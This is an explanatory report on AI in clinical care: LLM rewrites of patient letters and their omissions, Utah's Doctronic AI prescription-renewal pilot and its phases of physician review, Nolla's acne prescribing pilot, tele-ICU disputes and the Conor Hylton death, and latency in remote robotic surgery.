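*Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* (Reimann, Haug and colleagues, 2026) compared reports rewritten for patients by two doctors and by Google's Gemma 3 model. The 64 reports came from a German clinic for older people at risk of falls. Lay readers aged 65 to 91 gave the model's versions an average of 17.3 out of 20 and the doctors' versions 15.0. Both expert reviewers found the doctors' versions, which were about 65% longer, more complete.

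The lay readers rated clarity, tone and content, but the researchers asked only the experts about correctness and completeness. That was sensible, since a patient can't judge what is missing from a letter. For the same reason, a hospital could improve its patient satisfaction scores with rewrites that leave more out.

### Whether patients understand more

Patients seem to understand rewritten letters better, though the gains are modest in the more careful studies. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 533 patients four discharge notes each, two of them in plain language, and tested the patients on the content. According to the research site Rethinking Clinical Trials, tested understanding improved by 6.1%.

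*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports a larger effect. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with a conventional one. The researchers assigned letters by whether a participant's age was odd or even, which is weaker than proper randomisation.

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) used the Tübingen letters to test 48 actors trained to play patients in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*. Each actor read both versions of a letter, in random order, and answered questions in their own words with the text still on the screen. They missed 34.8% of the safety points with the original letter and 24.3% with the rewrite. The improvement was largest for drugs, where the share of points they stated in full rose from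 50.8% to 66.9%.

The researchers left out five of the 72 safety points because GPT-4 had dropped them from the rewrites, so the result measures only how well people understood the information GPT-4 kept. The actors were also well educated, and many real patients would probably have missed more.

Patients can feel well informed and still misunderstand their treatment. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, describes a British study in which ChatGPT lowered the reading age of letters only from 17 to 16. Even so, 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the treatment plan at 4.30 out of 5, up from 2.78. The rewrites may have helped in ways that a readability formula doesn't measure, but nobody tested whether the readers had understood the plan correctly.

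*Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Wuppertal in which 64 patients received a standard summary and another 64 received a version written by GPT-4o and reviewed by the treating doctor. The second group scored 9.6 points higher on a questionnaire about their knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after themselves. Confidence helps when the instructions are right, but a patient whose summary wrongly doubled a dose could also score highly.

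### Translation into other languages

Translation can also change the meaning. The word "once" means eleven in Spanish, so if software leaves it untranslated in "once a day", a Spanish speaker could read the phrase as an instruction to take eleven tablets.

Accuracy also varies by language. Khoong and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google Translate correctly translated 92% of sentences in emergency department instructions into Spanish but only 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused serious harm. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but a good result in Spanish is still weak evidence of accuracy in a language with much less training text.

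*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* describes two ways to check a translation. Software can convert the original and the translation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close they are, or clinicians can compare the two texts and rate them for accuracy, missing facts and safety. The first method takes little work, but almost any general measure would rate "take one tablet" and "take two tablets" as close in meaning, so a dangerous error may barely affect the score.

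US law requires a human check in many cases. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 federal rule under it covers machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the result in any of these circumstances:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English;
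- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions that include drug doses would almost certainly qualify. A nurse who speaks Spanish may not count as a qualified translator, because the rule requires demonstrated skill in writing and understanding both languages. The reviewer, like an interpreter, may also be liable for a careless mistake.

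The translation requirement took effect in July 2024. In March 2025 President Trump revoked an older executive order on language access, but that did not repeal the rule. When a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, it left the translation requirement in place.

The requirement for human review does not apply when software turns medical English into plain English. A hospital might therefore need a human to review the Spanish version of a letter but not the plain-English version it was translated from. If the plain-English version omits "only if weight rises", a translator who compares the Spanish only with that version will not see the omission, so the translator also needs the doctor's original letter.

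### Checking the rewrite

The usual safeguard is for a clinician to approve the text before the patient receives it. To notice an omission, the clinician has to read the original too. At NYU the two versions together averaged 1,858 words, which would take nearly eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Stanceski and colleagues warn that this review could add to clinicians' workload.

Under that pressure, many clinicians will read only the rewrite. They may catch medically absurd advice but miss that a line about ibuprofen was left out. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, automation bias affects reviewers too. Fluent writing probably makes it worse, because clumsy sentences make readers slow down.

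A second model can help with the search, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that such checkers can verify the statements in a clinical note but tend to miss what the note has left out. The *OmitEHR* results are similar. A checker based on GPT-5-mini found an omission that both doctors confirmed in only 12 of the 25 accounts, half as many as the specialised software. A hospital that uses a model to check rewrites should therefore test it on letters with known omissions.

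Showing the original beside the rewrite lets the patient, a relative or the next doctor compare them. Zaretsky and colleagues were less worried about omissions than about invented information, because patients could still get the original summary. That helps somewhat, but a patient who needs a rewrite is unlikely to find a warning the rewrite omitted among 1,520 words of medical language.

The comparison works better line by line. The hospital could copy each drug, dose and time exactly and put the explanation underneath, so that "one tablet each morning" stays visible whatever the model writes. Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC takes a related approach, extracting the parts of a direction before assembling the sentence. One drawback, as Stanceski and colleagues point out, is that details elsewhere in a discharge summary can affect what a drug instruction means. If the furosemide instruction is on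 page one and the condition for the second tablet is on page three, software that copies only the instruction loses the condition before any rewriting begins.

**Marking what the model added** would make the clinician's review more efficient. In the Tübingen letters, a doctor who checked only the 204 added sentences would have read about a quarter of the text and had the chance to catch 22 of the 31 errors. The marks would not reveal omissions, or flag "Take another tablet at 2 pm", because that sentence comes from the letter. If the model does the marking itself, it may also attribute an invented sentence to the doctor.

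In teach-back, an old technique, clinicians ask patients to repeat an instruction in their own words. It can reveal that the woman with heart failure thinks she needs the second tablet every day. But the nurse must compare her answer with the doctor's letter. If the nurse has only the rewrite and it gives the wrong dose, the patient will repeat that dose and the nurse will tell her she has understood.

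### Telling patients that AI wrote the text

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer saying that AI generated it, and must explain how to contact a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on the screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

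A message that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed is also exempt from the labeling requirement. This gives clinics a reason to have someone check the text, which is probably the law's most useful effect. But the law doesn't specify what the review must involve. A doctor could skim the rewrite for ten seconds and send it without a label, and the patient would have no way to tell whether the doctor had compared every line with the original.

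Texas has required a broader disclosure since January 2026. Healthcare providers there must tell patients if they use AI in relation to a service or treatment, normally no later than the day that service or treatment begins.

With only a general disclaimer, the patient still has to guess which parts to question. For the woman with heart failure, a more useful label would say that her doctor wrote the lines about furosemide and that software added the advice to drink plenty of water. She could then ask about the water before following that advice.

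## AI that renews an earlier doctor's prescription

A renewal usually repeats a prescription exactly, so the main danger is that the patient has changed since the doctor wrote it. For example, the kidneys remove the diabetes drug metformin from the body. If a patient's kidneys have weakened since a doctor prescribed it two years ago, the same daily dose can cause the drug to build up to a harmful level.

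In the United States, a prescription normally comes with a fixed number of refills, which the pharmacy supplies without asking the doctor again. Once those run out or the prescription expires, an authorized prescriber has to renew it. People often call renewals "refills" too, but a renewal requires a new decision. Renewals make up roughly 80% of medication activity, according to a Utah state announcement quoted by Government Technology.

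### What a doctor checks before renewing

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, holds that every refill calls for a reassessment, in which the clinician looks for side effects, new drug interactions and reasons to stop the drug, checks that the treatment still works, and adjusts the dose if necessary. The American College of Physicians pointed out in a letter to the board's chair that a refill request can also reveal a worsening illness.

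Everyday practice often falls short of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, using only the pharmacy's records. The office says precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. Without such data, nobody can say whether renewals get more or less careful review under an AI system than under the process it replaces.

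### How a request moves through the Doctronic system

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. Utah law lets the state's AI office temporarily suspend some state rules so that a company can test a product. The state and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025, and renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The state announced the pilot in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

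The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and ends the request if the name doesn't match.
3. The software queries Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription and dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
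4. The AI questions the patient about the drug and how they take it, the condition it treats, whether it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and tests, allergies, and symptoms.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

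The system must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. It must also escalate cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds" of complexity, but the proposal attached to the agreement gives no values for these thresholds. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point.

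Under the agreement, the AI can only repeat the earlier instruction or refer the patient to a doctor. It can't change a dose or start a new drug. If a woman reports dizziness on her blood-pressure tablets, it can send her to a doctor but can't halve her dose.

The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. In May, after the launch, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that several drugs had been removed, including one for irregular heartbeat.

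### Three phases of review

Doctors review less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts differ on these thresholds. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics reported that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug category, rather than the first 250 patients overall. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the categories, phase one could require 2,250 reviews or more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, although the agreement requires doctors to review every decision.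 The state can amend the plan in writing, which may explain some of the differences.

State officials told the medical board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one, not just reach the threshold, before phase two begins. The agreement names the measures to watch, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score.

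The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, the latest dated source on its phase. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state says it expects companies to disclose the current phase and the dates of any changes in public reports. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, but the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. The service was still available to patients in November.

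### What the results measure

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER, a public radio station, obtained the data Doctronic had reported to the state and published their findings on 22 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays the main figures. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety.

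"Completed" probably means that the AI recommended renewal and a doctor then approved it. The AI can't have acted alone throughout those months, because phase one required a doctor's approval.

The state's figures for the first five months look better, with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases and escalating the other 28%. If that rate applied to all 2,317 requests, the AI would have recommended almost 1,700 renewals. The 72% may exclude people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. That would explain much of the gap, but neither set of published figures shows whether they were excluded.

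Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report what the reviewing doctors decided. At those rates, 1,000 cases would divide like this:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved the renewal | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved it | 22 |
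| AI escalated the case and the doctor thought it was right to | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the doctor thought it was too cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's best-known figure, 97% agreement, counts a recommendation as correct if either doctor approved it. The first doctor agreed 91% of the time. A second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise but not lower the agreement rate. A stricter test would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, who might find a problem the first had missed.

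The 13 safety disagreements are compatible with the 97% figure. If neither doctor approved the other 3% of fewer than 600 recommendations, there would be fewer than 18 such cases, which could include all 13. In phase one, a doctor could stop each of the 13 renewals before it reached the pharmacy. In phase three, a monthly sample of 5–10% would include, on average, at most about one of them, and that patient might already be taking the drug.

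Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated unnecessarily. That would spare some patients a wait. But unless the software can reliably tell the 87 overcautious escalations from the 193 appropriate ones, it would also approve some cases that needed a doctor. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

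In a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Those patients had new complaints, and the study didn't test whether the AI could recognise when an old prescription no longer suited someone.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. In the spring, the state wrote on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. This is somewhat reassuring about the AI and the doctors working together, but it can't establish how safe the AI would be without them.

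The number of renewals is also small. Even 600 renewals with no serious harm would be consistent with a true rate of serious harm of about one in 200. And people can report a harm only if they connect it with the renewal, which is difficult when a drug slowly damages a patient's bones or kidneys.

The five-month results came from Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since started a separate review by ten volunteer clinicians, who could check the company's ratings if they can also see the patients' other medical records.

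### Blood tests that the system never receives

Suppose the man on metformin asks Doctronic for a renewal. The name on his bottle matches his own, and Surescripts shows that he has collected the drug on time at the same dose. His kidneys have weakened, but he feels well because failing kidneys often cause no symptoms at first. When the AI asks about recent tests, he truthfully says that he had one last month. The result shows the decline, but it is in a hospital record and nobody has told him.

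The AI has no conflicting information, so it recommends renewal. The mismatch goes unnoticed even though the software followed every rule and the patient answered every question honestly.

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi made this argument in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. They noted that public materials do not show that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. According to Nonalgorithmic, which quotes them, they wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

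The AI office accepts much of this. In its memorandum, it calls a full medical record a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data a fill record. The fill record can lack a new diagnosis, a low blood-pressure reading or a note from a hospital stay, and it may still list a drug that a doctor has stopped.

A doctor's review doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The 91% agreement rate measures how often doctors would renew the drug based on the information the AI had gathered. If the man's kidney result is missing, the doctor and the AI can agree and both be wrong. However, in the 9% of cases where the first doctor didn't approve the renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

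The office decided not to require access to medical records. Doctronic must instead encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and must ask those who refuse why. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that emergency departments, pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew drugs without full records. But it conceded that those settings often have other information, such as a physical examination or a pharmacist who knows the patient, and that old records matter most in the long-term conditions Doctronic handles.

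The office's other argument is weaker. It reasoned that compulsory records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood tests; furosemide, which can disturb the body's salts; and metformin. In the same memorandum, the office proposed laboratory checks for several drugs on the list, which is hard to reconcile with its claim.

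Those proposed checks partly answer Jaiswal and colleagues. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, Doctronic's AI would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a doctor. Current laboratory values would also have to be on file. Software can't assess a missing kidney result, but it can hold the renewal if its designers made that result a requirement.

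That rule would have protected the man in the example if it had applied to metformin. But it would also delay renewals for people who haven't had a recent test, and some would run out of tablets while they waited. Giving them a short supply and requiring a test before the next one would reduce that risk. The office proposed something similar for apixaban, with a first renewal of 30 days and a doctor's visit at about day 90.

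### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

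The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who directs professional licensing in Utah, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting.

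That was a reasonable answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, although a doctor's review can't make up for a missing test result. It responded poorly to the board's broader objection, because the plan is to stop reviewing every renewal in advance. The American College of Physicians was referring to the later phases when it warned that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

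The board and the AI office have since talked. At a public session in June, board members discussed forming a working group with the office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). That month, board member James Sutton said the state had begun by asking how to have AI renew prescriptions when it should have asked whether to. In August, Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the working group now existed.

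### The case for easier access

The case for the pilot is that many people stop taking drugs they need. Mello notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctor shortages and the cost of a visit can make it harder to renew a prescription. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. The company's founders told Fortune that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes of the conversation starting.

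The AI office cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal service could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking a medicine because of side effects, cost or doubts about it. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the medicine.

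Whether the pilot does more good than harm depends partly on who uses it. A woman who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets may be safer with a renewal based on incomplete information than with no renewal. For someone who would have seen a doctor, the AI may replace a visit at which the doctor would have noticed a problem. The office doesn't yet know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. It also said in its spring update that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

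A useful trial would therefore follow the patients whose requests the AI didn't complete, who make up about three-quarters of the total. Some may have had a prompt renewal from a Doctronic doctor, and others may have gone without their medicine. The prompt renewals would count in favour of the service even though the AI didn't issue them.

### Nolla and first prescriptions for acne

A second Utah pilot, which began in autumn 2026, lets an AI make the first prescribing decision. Adults with acne that isn't severe send photographs of their face and answer structured questions through an app from Nolla Health. The AI then chooses from treatment plans the company has approved in advance. All the drugs are applied to the skin, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains.

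The stages resemble Doctronic's but are shorter. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and doctors review them daily. After that, they check a weekly sample. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

When Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, a doctor has already decided that this patient should take this drug, and the question is whether that decision still holds. Nolla's AI has no earlier prescription to pass on. Nolla's doctors decide in advance which treatments suit certain kinds of acne, but after the first 100 patients, a prescription can go out without a doctor looking at the patient's face. Nolla's AI is therefore an intermediary for an individual doctor's judgment only while a doctor approves each case.

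The likely errors differ too. When Nolla treats someone for the first time, it can't renew an outdated prescription, but it can mistake another skin condition, such as rosacea, for acne, and it has no earlier diagnosis to check against. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Choosing the wrong cream will usually do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner, so Nolla's shorter review period may be reasonable, even though its AI makes more of the decision.

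Nolla also provides refills. When a patient returns for one, the AI has to reconsider an earlier decision, which it may have made itself. A new photograph would help by showing whether the skin had improved or become inflamed. The app would also need to ask each time whether the patient had become pregnant, since that matters for some acne creams and wouldn't be visible in the photograph.

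## Remote doctors and surgeons working through bedside equipment

A doctor who watches a patient over a video link or operates through a robot can react within seconds, whereas a renewed prescription may repeat a judgment made years ago. But the doctor knows only what the equipment transmits, and someone in the room has to do whatever the equipment can't.

### What the remote doctor can see

A telepresence robot is a screen, camera and microphone on a motorised stand. It brings the doctor's face and voice to the bedside, while the staff there provide the treatment. Krasniansky's *Navigating Sensitive Hospital Conversations in the Age of Telemedicine* describes how a doctor in Fremont, California, used one in 2019 to tell Ernest Quintana, aged 79, that he probably had only days to live. The hospital reportedly required a staff member to be in the room for video consultations, but allegedly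 nobody offered Quintana that support. A nurse could have checked what he had understood and stayed with him after the call.

In remote intensive care, or tele-ICU, critical-care specialists called intensivists supervise patients in several hospitals from a central office. Telemedicine covered about 18% of US intensive care beds in 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit*. Semuels (2026) reports in *Inside the Troubling Rise of TeleICUs* that more hospitals are adopting tele-ICU as they struggle with costs.

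The remote doctor usually has the patient's chart, a camera and a live feed from the monitors. Moritz's *Telehealth ICU Sued for Death of Dental School Student* reports that heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing rate can refresh every second. Those readings therefore avoid the long delays of hand-typed charts.

Much of a bedside examination never reaches the feed, though. To judge how severe a patient's alcohol withdrawal is, for example, a nurse asks about nausea, looks for sweating and agitation, and has the patient hold out both arms to check for a tremor. The nurse then scores the findings on a standard scale called CIWA. If nobody does this, the remote doctor sees only a fast pulse, which pain, infection or dehydration could also cause.

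### Settling disagreements

*Handling Disagreements Between Telehealth Critical Care and Bedside Providers* (Neustadt, 2023) works through two cases from a hospital risk manager's point of view. In one, a radiologist is about to remove a blood clot and wants the patient sedated, with a breathing tube. The hospital asks a remote doctor to write the ventilator and sedation orders. Based on the chart, she thinks the patient's heart could stop. Nurses carry messages between the two doctors, and neither changes their mind.

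Neustadt advises the doctors to check that they have the same facts, because the chart can be out of date when a patient's condition is changing quickly. They should then speak directly. The remote doctor should give specific reasons for her concern and discuss alternatives, such as inserting the tube while the patient is awake. If she still disagrees, she should say so and record factually what each of them did.

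A direct conversation matters because a relayed objection tends to lose its reasons. Hearing "She's worried about the heart" helps the radiologist much less than hearing which finding in the chart worried her. But a conversation doesn't settle who will write the orders if the radiologist decides to go ahead and the remote doctor doesn't want to sign them. A hospital should decide in advance which doctor will write them.

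In the other case, there is no time for a long discussion. A nurse anaesthetist has put a breathing tube into a patient whose oxygen level keeps falling. The remote doctor, watching on camera, suspects that the tube is in the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. The nurse disagrees. The doctor asks him to take it out and try again, but the patient's heart stops before he does. The next day, he complains that she pressured him.

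In Neustadt's view, the remote doctor had to raise her suspicion, and the nurse anaesthetist had to consider it and explain which signs showed that the tube was in the right place. Pressure from a doctor doesn't remove the nurse anaesthetist's own duty to the patient, a point developed in the law on nurses.

He had looked down the patient's throat, and she could see that the oxygen level was still falling. A sensor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath coming out of the tube would have helped them both, because gas from the stomach contains very little carbon dioxide. When people at both ends can see the same reading, they can settle some disputes faster than they could with a rule about who is in charge.

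### The Brazilian trial

*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira, Noritomi and colleagues, JAMA, 2024) reports a trial of whether a remote specialist improves results. The researchers randomly assigned 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals to continue as usual or to add remote rounds. On weekdays, an intensivist joined the local team by video and went through a care plan for each patient. The units with remote rounds also received 19 treatment protocols and monthly meetings about their performance.

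Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials in the field, gives results for 15,230 patients. Intensive care stays averaged 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the result was compatible with anything from a 5% shorter stay to a 24% longer one with remote rounds. In the remote group, 41.6% of patients died in hospital, compared with 40.2% in the other group, and there was also no clear difference after adjustment. The remote group was sicker at the start in at least one respect, since more of its patients were on ventilators at admission.

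The remote doctors made 151,723 recommendations, an average of nearly five per visit. The local teams accepted 74% of them and turned down slightly more than one per visit. These figures can't show who was right. A refusal may mean that the local doctor knew something that wasn't visible on camera, or that the local team rejected a good suggestion.

Accepted advice may also fail to help if the unit can't act on it. ISGlobal, one of the institutes behind the trial, suggests in *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) that some units lacked the staff or resources to benefit fully. Remote visits took place on only 68% of eligible days, and about three-quarters of patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

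The trial tested advice given at a scheduled time of day, not a service that watches patients all night and can give orders itself. *Managed Critical Care* points out that earlier studies took too little account of how much authority the remote doctor had. A 2021 meta-analysis cited by Critical Care Reviews linked decision-making authority with lower mortality and shorter stays. But such reviews rely heavily on studies without random assignment, and hospitals that give remote doctors more authority may differ in other ways too.

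Some results are more favourable. *Hospital length of stay falls after tele-ICU implementation in safety-net hospitals* (Hornick, 2026) reports that stays at four US hospitals were 1.7 days shorter 18 months after they introduced the service. But this was a before-and-after comparison, presented by the founder of a tele-ICU company. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* reports that a telemedicine programme in a randomised trial in Berlin made intensive care teams follow good practice more consistently but did not directly improve patients' outcomes. The plan itself is for a second Brazilian trial, in 25 units, which adds remote support from other professions to the intensivist's rounds.

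### The death of Conor Hylton

Conor Hylton, a 26-year-old dental student, died in August 2024 at the Milford campus of Bridgeport Hospital in Connecticut. DrBicuspid's *Dental student’s death triggers lawsuit* reports that his parents are suing the hospital's owner, Yale New Haven Health, and Northeast Medical Group, part of the same organisation.

Hylton came to the emergency department at about 11 am on 14 August with severe abdominal pain. Doctors diagnosed pancreatitis, alcohol withdrawal and other problems, and staff moved him to intensive care as he got worse. The unit had no intensivist on site and relied on remote ones. At about 4:30 the next morning, according to the complaint, he became unresponsive, appeared to have a seizure and vomited, and his heart slowed. Staff could not revive him, and a remote clinician pronounced him dead over video.

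*Patient Dies in Telehealth ICU With No Doctors Present* reports the family's main allegations. They say the assigned hospitalist, a doctor who looks after inpatients, never examined Hylton in the intensive care unit, nobody scored the severity of his alcohol withdrawal, and nobody told them he was going to a unit without an on-site specialist. According to Fierce Healthcare, they also say they would have refused such care, and allege that the telehealth model raises profits by letting the hospital treat more patients with fewer intensivists.

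Connecticut's Department of Public Health finished its own investigation in July 2025 and found that the hospital "failed to ensure quality medical care was provided." It also found that staff had not carried out nursing assessments as the physician had ordered or communicated Hylton's needs effectively. According to the state's report, as cited by Moritz, no doctor saw Hylton in person during the four hours after his transfer. When the remote clinician ordered a breathing tube, the on-site clinician got lost on the way to the unit, causing a delay of about ten minutes.

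The inspectors' findings support important parts of the complaint, but the family must still prove that the failures caused his death. The Hartford Courant reported the lawsuit on 17 March 2026, and the family amended it soon afterwards. According to reports that spring, the case was still pending and Yale New Haven Health had declined to comment on the claims.

According to Moritz, hospital policy made the on-site hospitalist responsible for attending to patients. Yale New Haven Health's *Now in a new location, Tele-ICU team marks 10 years* describes the remote service as an extra level of expert care overnight. A remote doctor adds safety only if the on-site doctor still comes. If the bedside team believes that the remote specialist is managing the patient, and the specialist believes that the hospitalist has examined him, the patient can receive less care from two doctors than he would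 from one.

### How remote surgery works

In remote surgery, the instruments are already inside the patient, so a surgeon's instruction takes effect within a fraction of a second. The surgeon in ordinary robotic surgery sits at a console in the operating room, and a cable connects it to the robot. Telesurgery replaces the cable with a network:

1. The surgeon moves two hand controls, and the console measures each movement.
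2. The network carries the measurements to the patient's hospital as a stream of small packets of data.
3. A computer beside the patient converts them into movements of the robot's joints.
4. A camera inside the patient sends the picture back to the surgeon.

A foot pedal called the clutch disconnects the controls so that the surgeon can reposition both hands without moving the instruments. At the operating table, an assistant and nurses insert and change the instruments, while an anaesthetist keeps the patient stable. They can see the patient's whole body and the outside of the robot, which the surgeon's camera doesn't show.

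Surgeons have used such systems on patients for 25 years, but mostly in isolated operations and small series. The strongest evidence so far is *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a trial by Ye Wang and colleagues that The BMJ published in January 2026. They randomly assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour. The operation succeeded in 100% of the remote group and 94.44% of the local group, according to Particle.news' *First Randomized Trial Finds Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Surgery Over Long Distances*. The result met the researchers' goal of showing that remote surgery was at most 10 percentage points worse.

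Particle.news' *First Randomized Trial Finds Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Outcomes Over Long Distances* reports that 32 patients had remote surgery after nine withdrew. Even if all 32 operations succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. Every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic procedures. The trial shows that experts can do these operations well over a good network, but it is too small to show how often a rare connection failure would injure someone.

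Long-distance telesurgery remains experimental in the United States. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved a device for it by October 2025, but had granted an exemption that allowed a surgeon in Florida to remove the prostate of a man in Angola, nearly 7,000 miles away. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci surgical robot, has demonstrated telesurgery software, but MedTech Dive reported in 2025 that neither the US nor the EU had cleared it. Companies were still preparing in September 2026 for a day when more patients might have the option, according to Kelly's *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (2026).

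### Why delay matters

Imagine a surgeon whose hand moves at 40 mm per second over a connection with a total delay of 250 milliseconds (ms), or a quarter of a second. The delay covers the command's trip to the robot and the picture's trip back. During that time, the hand travels:

40 mm/s × 0.25 s = 10 mm

If the surgeon stops the moment the picture shows the instrument touching an artery, they have already sent commands for another 10 mm of movement. Their reaction time adds to this distance.

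Motion scaling makes the instrument move less than the surgeon's hand, which reduces how far it travels before the surgeon sees the result. With a scale of 0.3, a hand moving at 40 mm per second drives the instrument at 12 mm per second, so the instrument travels 3 mm during a delay of 0.25 seconds. Scaling also slows the work, because the hand must move 100 mm to move the instrument 30 mm, and the surgeon may have to press the clutch and reposition the hand partway.

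| Situation | Total delay | Unseen travel at 40 mm/s | With a scale of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
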